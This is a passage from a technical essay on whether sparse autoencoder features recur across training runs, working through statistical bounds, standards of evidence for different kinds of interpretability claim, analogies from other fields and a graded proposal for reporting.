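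Any future agreement threshold will need a precise definition, because 0.8 already has three meanings in this literature. Song and colleagues use it for an average cosine similarity, Méloux and colleagues for an overlap between lists, and Mahale for a share of analyses. If 80% of the latents in a dictionary had a perfect match in another run and the other 20% had nothing similar, the average similarity would be about 0.8, but the Jaccard index would be 0.67.

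### Whether features need to recur at all

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. They accept that exploring features from a single run has value, and that a small applied project might do better to spend its budget on longer training, but they want researchers in that case to list the missing consistency check as a limitation. For claims about causes or safety, they argue that researchers must define how much stability is enough and verify it. They do not propose a threshold, and they did not intend their average similarity of about 0.80 to be used as one.

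Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the space of activations, not as a complete list of the features the model truly uses. Two dictionaries can then differ without either being wrong, as long as each is useful. But this view also means we can't use a dictionary as a checklist to verify that a model will never lie.

Other researchers judge features mainly by what people can do with them. Barez and colleagues call one version of this approach "pragmatic interpretability", which they describe as oriented towards proxy tasks and safety interventions. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens were about as good as those trained on 500 million at concentrating a known concept in a single latent, and sometimes better. The small-data SAEs also did nearly as well on a test that removes the latents for one category and checks whether other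 categories are unaffected. For BatchTopK on Gemma, however, the two kinds of SAE shared only 2% of their features. Someone who needs a latent that detects a known concept may therefore not need the whole dictionary to recur.

Each of these positions suits a different kind of claim, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on a small model of patients' medical histories and found that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds. It therefore treats individual features as statistical properties of the model's representation and warns against using them as robust biomarkers. Its main findings about predicting deaths seemed to hold across the runs examined, though it didn't measure how much they varied.

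### What each claim needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts published claims into three levels by the evidence behind them. At the lowest level, researchers show that they can read some information from the activations. At the next, they change the activations and observe the effect. Claims that "the model uses X to do Y" belong to the highest level, even if researchers never present them as causal. Hedges such as "may encode" don't move a claim to a lower level, which seems right, since "may" doesn't change what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

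Agreement between dictionaries has a different role in each kind of claim:

| Claim | What should recur in a new run | What other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature exists" | A matching latent | Proof that the model uses it, if "exists" means more than a reliable pattern |
| "This direction steers the model" | Nothing, if the direction is public | A larger effect than random directions of the same strength |
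| "These ten features explain the behaviour" | All ten, or another set with the same combined effect | A change in the behaviour when researchers remove them |
| "The model has no feature for X" | Its absence | Proof that the method would have found the feature |

### Claims that a feature exists

A second training run is unnecessary if "this feature exists" means only that one latent in one dictionary responds to legal citations. If it means that SAE training reliably finds such a feature, we need to know the probability p that the feature reappears in another run.

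A feature with reappearance probability p appears in all of n independent new runs with probability pⁿ. If it does appear in all of them, we can reject any value of p for which this result would have had less than a 5% chance. The remaining values have a lower limit of

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for a feature that appears in none of the new runs:

| New runs | Found in all: p is at least | Found in none: p is at most |
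|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

These limits are stricter than those in AOAC International's table, where three positives out of three count as evidence for a probability of at least 50%. The exact limit for three runs is 37%. With dozens of runs, the two methods give nearly the same limits.

Ten appearances in ten runs support a probability of at least 0.74, but a single miss lowers that bound to 0.61. To show that p is at least 0.90, a researcher needs 29 runs with no misses or 46 with one miss.

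The limits apply to a feature chosen before the new runs. If someone trains five more dictionaries and then picks out the features that appeared in all of them, some will have done so by chance. In the GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, about 6,200 of the 16,384 features were neither stable nor unstable. If each had a 0.6 probability of reappearing in a given run, about 480 would appear in all five by chance. At least 6,600 of the stable features should also appear in all five, so most of the selected features would still be reliable. In a dictionary with few stable features, those selected by chance could be the majority.

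Even a high reappearance probability applies only to the conditions of the test, and every run could still make the same mistake.

### Claims that a direction steers the model

A steering direction is a fixed list of numbers, so other researchers can download it and test it on the same model. Its effect doesn't depend on whether another SAE would have found it. Researchers should compare it with random directions of the same strength, on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

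Recurrence matters if the researcher makes the broader claim that the *feature* has this effect, because its counterpart in another dictionary should then have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on two image models. The study removed one latent's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. It then did the same with the matching latent from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The error is

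ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change.

In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. With the matches shuffled among the trained latents, none passed. In the 12% setting, 512 of 2,560 pairs had a similarity above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder vectors, but 208 of these failed.

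There is a simple reason why the usual cut-off is too loose for this purpose. At the layer where the SAE operates, the same error can be written as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations over many inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair can pass only if this minimum is at most 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.87. With c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents fire in perfect proportion. Two latents can therefore count as one feature in most seed studies but still be too different to replace each other in an experiment.

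This formula takes much less computation than running the rest of the model for every latent, and it predicted the wrong result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of these errors persisted on new images. In that pair, the two latents did nearly the same thing at the layer but had clearly different effects on the output. For an important claim, the researcher should therefore check the output itself. These experiments removed latents from image models, whereas steering usually adds a direction to a language model, so the shares may not transfer.

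### Claims about a set of features

A claim that ten features explain a behaviour is much more fragile than a claim about any one of them. If each feature has a reappearance probability of 0.75 and they reappear independently, all ten reappear in a new run with probability

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

If ten features each have a 0.95 probability of reappearing, independently of one another, all ten will reappear only about 60% of the time. For all ten to reappear 90% of the time, each would need a probability of about 0.99.

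The true figure could be higher or lower, because the features may not reappear independently. Some runs may be better than others, in which case the features would tend to appear or disappear together. Without assuming independence, if ten features each reappear in 95% of runs, all ten could reappear together in 50% to 95% of runs. If each reappears in 75% of runs, the range is 0% to 75%. The researcher should therefore count how often the whole set reappears instead of multiplying the individual rates.

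Using a dictionary's average for each feature causes a separate error, because some features are much more reliable than others. The image-model study shows how large this error can be. It checked whether each latent passed the output test with its match in all four other runs:

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Expected to pass in all four runs if all latents were alike | Did pass in all four runs |
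|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 0.02% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 3% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 24% | 58% |

The same latents tend to pass every time, so an explanation built from them could do much better than the average would imply, but a researcher has to know which ones they are. If ten features were picked at random from the main GPT-2 dictionary, where 52% are stable, the chance that all ten were stable would be about 0.1%.

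Requiring all ten features to reappear may also be too strict. If nine reappear and the tenth accounts for 1% of the effect, the explanation still holds for most purposes. A better test would repeat the entire analysis with each new dictionary, removing the features it selects and measuring the change in behaviour. The researcher could then report how much of the original effect came from features that reappeared. If a different set of ten works equally well, the behaviour has more than one adequate description, and the claim should be about the effect the two sets share.

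### Claims that a feature is absent

If no latent in a dictionary responds to a concept, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may not represent the concept, the SAE may have missed it, or the SAE may have spread it over several latents. Comparing dictionaries can help identify only the second, and only if some runs find the feature.

The evidence is weak. According to the table of limits, a feature missing from ten new runs could still have a reappearance probability as high as 0.26, and one missing from 59 runs could still have a probability as high as 0.05. A feature that no SAE of this kind can learn would be missing however many runs were done.

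A claim that a feature is absent needs a positive control, such as the artificial direction proposed for the interlaboratory trial. The claim would then be that the model has no feature for X stronger than the weakest signal the SAEs reliably detect. This limit would be optimistic if natural features are harder to find than the artificial direction.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of X is a useful second check. If it can detect X from the activations but no latent does, the dictionary has missed X. If the classifier also fails, that is some evidence that the model doesn't represent X, though the model could represent it in a form the classifier can't detect.

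### The two-thirds rule in drug testing

Other fields have set rules for how often repeated results must agree. In drug trials, laboratories measure how much of a drug is in patients' blood. ICH M10, a 2022 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, requires them to remeasure 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, a check called incurred sample reanalysis. For chromatographic methods, at least two-thirds of the repeats must differ from the original result by no more than 20% of the average of the two.

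The rule protects against problems that may not appear in prepared test samples. A laboratory normally validates its method on blood with a known amount of the drug added. Blood from a patient who took the drug also contains breakdown products, some of which can turn back into the drug during storage or processing.

This rule effectively limits random error. If errors follow a normal distribution, two-thirds of differences lie within 0.97 standard deviations of zero. The standard deviation of a difference can therefore be at most about 21%, which means about 15% for a single measurement. The guideline's usual limit for precision is also 15%.

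Two-thirds would be a poor pass mark for SAE features. A feature that fails to match may be missing altogether, whereas a failed repeat blood test still leaves the laboratory with two concentrations, which may differ by only 25%. The two-thirds rule also applies to the method as a whole, so a dictionary could pass with a third of its features missing from the next run, and a researcher interested in one feature would not know whether it was among them.

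Two parts of the laboratory procedure do apply to SAEs. Laboratories repeat tests on both real and prepared samples, and SAE researchers should likewise repeat theirs on real activations as well as synthetic data. Someone studying a few hundred latents could also choose which ones to retest before looking at the new dictionaries.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have a similar problem when they search thousands of variables for the few that predict an outcome, such as genes that predict a disease. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's 2010 paper *Stability selection* proposes repeating the search on many random halves of the data and keeping only the variables that the search selects often enough. Unlike most pass rules, it comes with a limit on the number of mistakes:

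E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

V is the number of false selections, p is the number of candidate variables, q is the average number selected from each half, and π is the required selection frequency, which must be above one half. Suppose there are 1,000 genes, each search selects 20 on average, and a gene must appear in at least 75% of the searches. The expected number of false selections is then at most 400 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.8.

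The guarantee assumes that the search is no worse than random guessing and that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. The second assumption would almost certainly fail for SAEs. For instance, when two features often occur together, SAEs can learn the same wrong mixture of them in every run, so some false features are far more likely to recur than others.

The formula also needs a fixed list of candidates, but an SAE can learn any direction. We could use every distinct feature found in any run as the list. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs contain roughly 125,000 of them, and each run selects 32,768. Even with a required frequency of 0.95, the formula would allow up to about 9,500 false features, more than a quarter of a dictionary. Adding more runs would lengthen the list and lower that limit, even if the extra candidates were all noise. The meaning of "false" is also unclear,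 since SAE training has no outcome for features to predict.

Training each new SAE on a different random half of the text would still be useful, because it would test whether a feature depends on a few unusual documents. Most seed studies can't test this because they give every run the same text. Using random halves would take no extra compute, though each SAE would see less varied data.

### The irreproducible discovery rate

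Geneticists often compare two ranked lists, such as the places on the genome where a protein seems to bind in two repeats of an experiment. *Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (Li, Brown, Huang and Bickel, 2011) introduced the irreproducible discovery rate for comparing such lists. The method assumes that the lists contain both real signals, which tend to rank high in both experiments, and noise, whose ranks in one experiment are unrelated to its ranks in the other. It estimates the probability that each entry is noise, and the researcher keeps entries from the top of the list as long as the average probability for the kept entries stays below a chosen limit.

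Suppose five binding sites have noise probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.40. The first four average 0.04 and all five average 0.11, so a researcher who limits the average to 0.05 keeps the first four. The rule protects people who use the list from spending time on sites that a repeat experiment would not find.

This approach improves on a fixed cut-off because it estimates the boundary between signal and noise from the data. Paulo and Belrose's matched pairs also fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so a similar model could estimate the probability that each pair is a real match. A pair with a similarity of 0.69 would then count as borderline rather than as a failure.

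The method does not transfer directly to SAEs. It requires a score for each site from each of two experiments, and genome positions identify the same site in both. SAE latents have no shared positions, so researchers match them by similarity, which can't then also serve as the two independent scores. They could rank latents by how often they fire, but frequency is a poor guide to which ones will reappear in another training run.

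Geneticists have also learned that repeatable signals can be false. Some regions of the genome give a strong signal in almost any experiment of this type, regardless of which protein is being studied. ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, publishes a list of these regions so that researchers can exclude them. SAE researchers could publish a similar list of features that also appear in SAEs trained on a language model with random weights.

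### A graded proposal

The following scheme is a proposal, and its numbers are judgements. It asks for more evidence as the cost of being wrong rises:

| Type of claim | Minimum evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory lead | One dictionary, with its weights, seed and settings made public | "A latent in this dictionary fires on X" |
| Published feature | A match in all of 10 new runs, with similar activations | "SAEs trained this way usually find a feature for X" |
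| Safety claim | A match in all of 29 new runs by one group and 10 by another, plus tests on the behaviour itself | "SAEs trained this way almost always find a feature for X, and it affects behaviour Y" |

**Exploratory leads.** A lead needs no minimum agreement rate. The researcher should report how often the latent fires and, if possible, how likely it is to recur. The six single-run statistics that Lim and colleagues combined can provide this estimate. A classifier trained on these statistics from Pythia 70M scored 0.82 on Pythia 410M, and one trained on Pythia 410M itself scored 0.83 (guessing would score 0.5). On GPT-2, the Pythia 70M classifier scored 0.77 with the statistics rescaled for that model, but only 0.41 without rescaling. A classifier trained on SAEs from early in training also did poorly on finished SAEs. The estimate can help researchers choose which latents to test in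 more runs, but it can't replace those runs.

For a published feature, matches in all ten new runs support a reappearance probability of at least 0.74. If ten runs would take too much compute, matches in all of five runs can support the weaker claim that the feature reappears more often than not. The researcher should publish the count and the resulting lower bound, so that readers can treat nine matches out of ten as slightly weaker evidence rather than a failure. The new runs should use different text samples as well as different seeds. The researcher should also report the match rate at several cut-offs and the rate expected by chance. If the claim concerns what the feature does, the matching latents should have similar effects on the model's output.

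Training repeat dictionaries costs little for small models. At the training speed and rental price used earlier, ten dictionaries like those of Song and colleagues would cost at most about $1,000, and 29 would cost about $2,800. Dictionaries for the largest models would cost far more, and researchers who can't afford repeats should use the wording for a lead.

Safety claims require results from a second group because some differences won't show up however many seeds one laboratory runs. The groups should report their results separately, because pooling them could hide a feature that one group always finds and the other often misses.

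Whether another run would find the same latent matters little for a monitor that checks one latent for signs of deception, because its developers can keep using the same dictionary. They need to know how often the monitor misses deception and how often it raises a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies, with test cases in place of runs. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent cases, its detection rate on cases of that kind is probably at least 90%. Recurrence becomes important when the developers update the model and have to train a new SAE.

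Researchers should require a latent to recur across runs before they treat it as reassuring, but not before they treat it as a concern, since a latent found in only one run may still track dangerous behaviour. Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores can favour common patterns over rare but important ones, including features for less widely spoken languages or minority groups. A strict agreement threshold could make this worse if researchers discarded every latent that fell below it. A claim that a model has *no* dangerous feature should not rest on agreement between dictionaries, however high the rate. It needs a stated detection limit and direct tests of the model's behaviour.

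An agreement threshold that varied with the kind of feature, much as the HorRat adjusts for concentration, would be better than a fixed one. SAE researchers would first need results from many groups to set it.

### When to claim a subspace

When individual latents change from run to run but together cover much the same directions, the researcher should claim a subspace instead of a feature. For example, if every run finds the same plane for the days of the week but divides it into different latents, the researcher can fairly say "the model represents the days of the week in this plane" but not "the model has a Tuesday feature".

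A claim that two runs find the same subspace needs its own chance level. In a space with d dimensions, a random subspace with k dimensions captures on average k/d of the squared length of any direction. For a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this is 0.3%, so a large overlap between two runs would be unlikely by chance. For a subspace with 480 dimensions, about the effective size of the region that GPT-2's unstable latents cover, it is 63%, and a claim about such a large region gives little information about any particular concept.

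The researcher should choose the group of latents in each run by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking those that fire on the names of days. Picking the latents that give the best overlap would make agreement look better than it is. The subspaces from different runs should overlap well above chance, and removing each subspace from the activations should have a similar effect on the model.

Two dictionaries can cover the same subspace but divide the inputs among their latents so differently that a weighted sum of one dictionary's latents can't reproduce a latent from the other. The image-model study tried to rebuild each latent's contribution from a weighted sum of all the latents in another run. Among the 3,814 pairs without a close match, at most 33 then passed the output test. When two dictionaries differ in this way, the evidence supports a claim about the region of activation space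 they share, but not about what any one latent in it represents.
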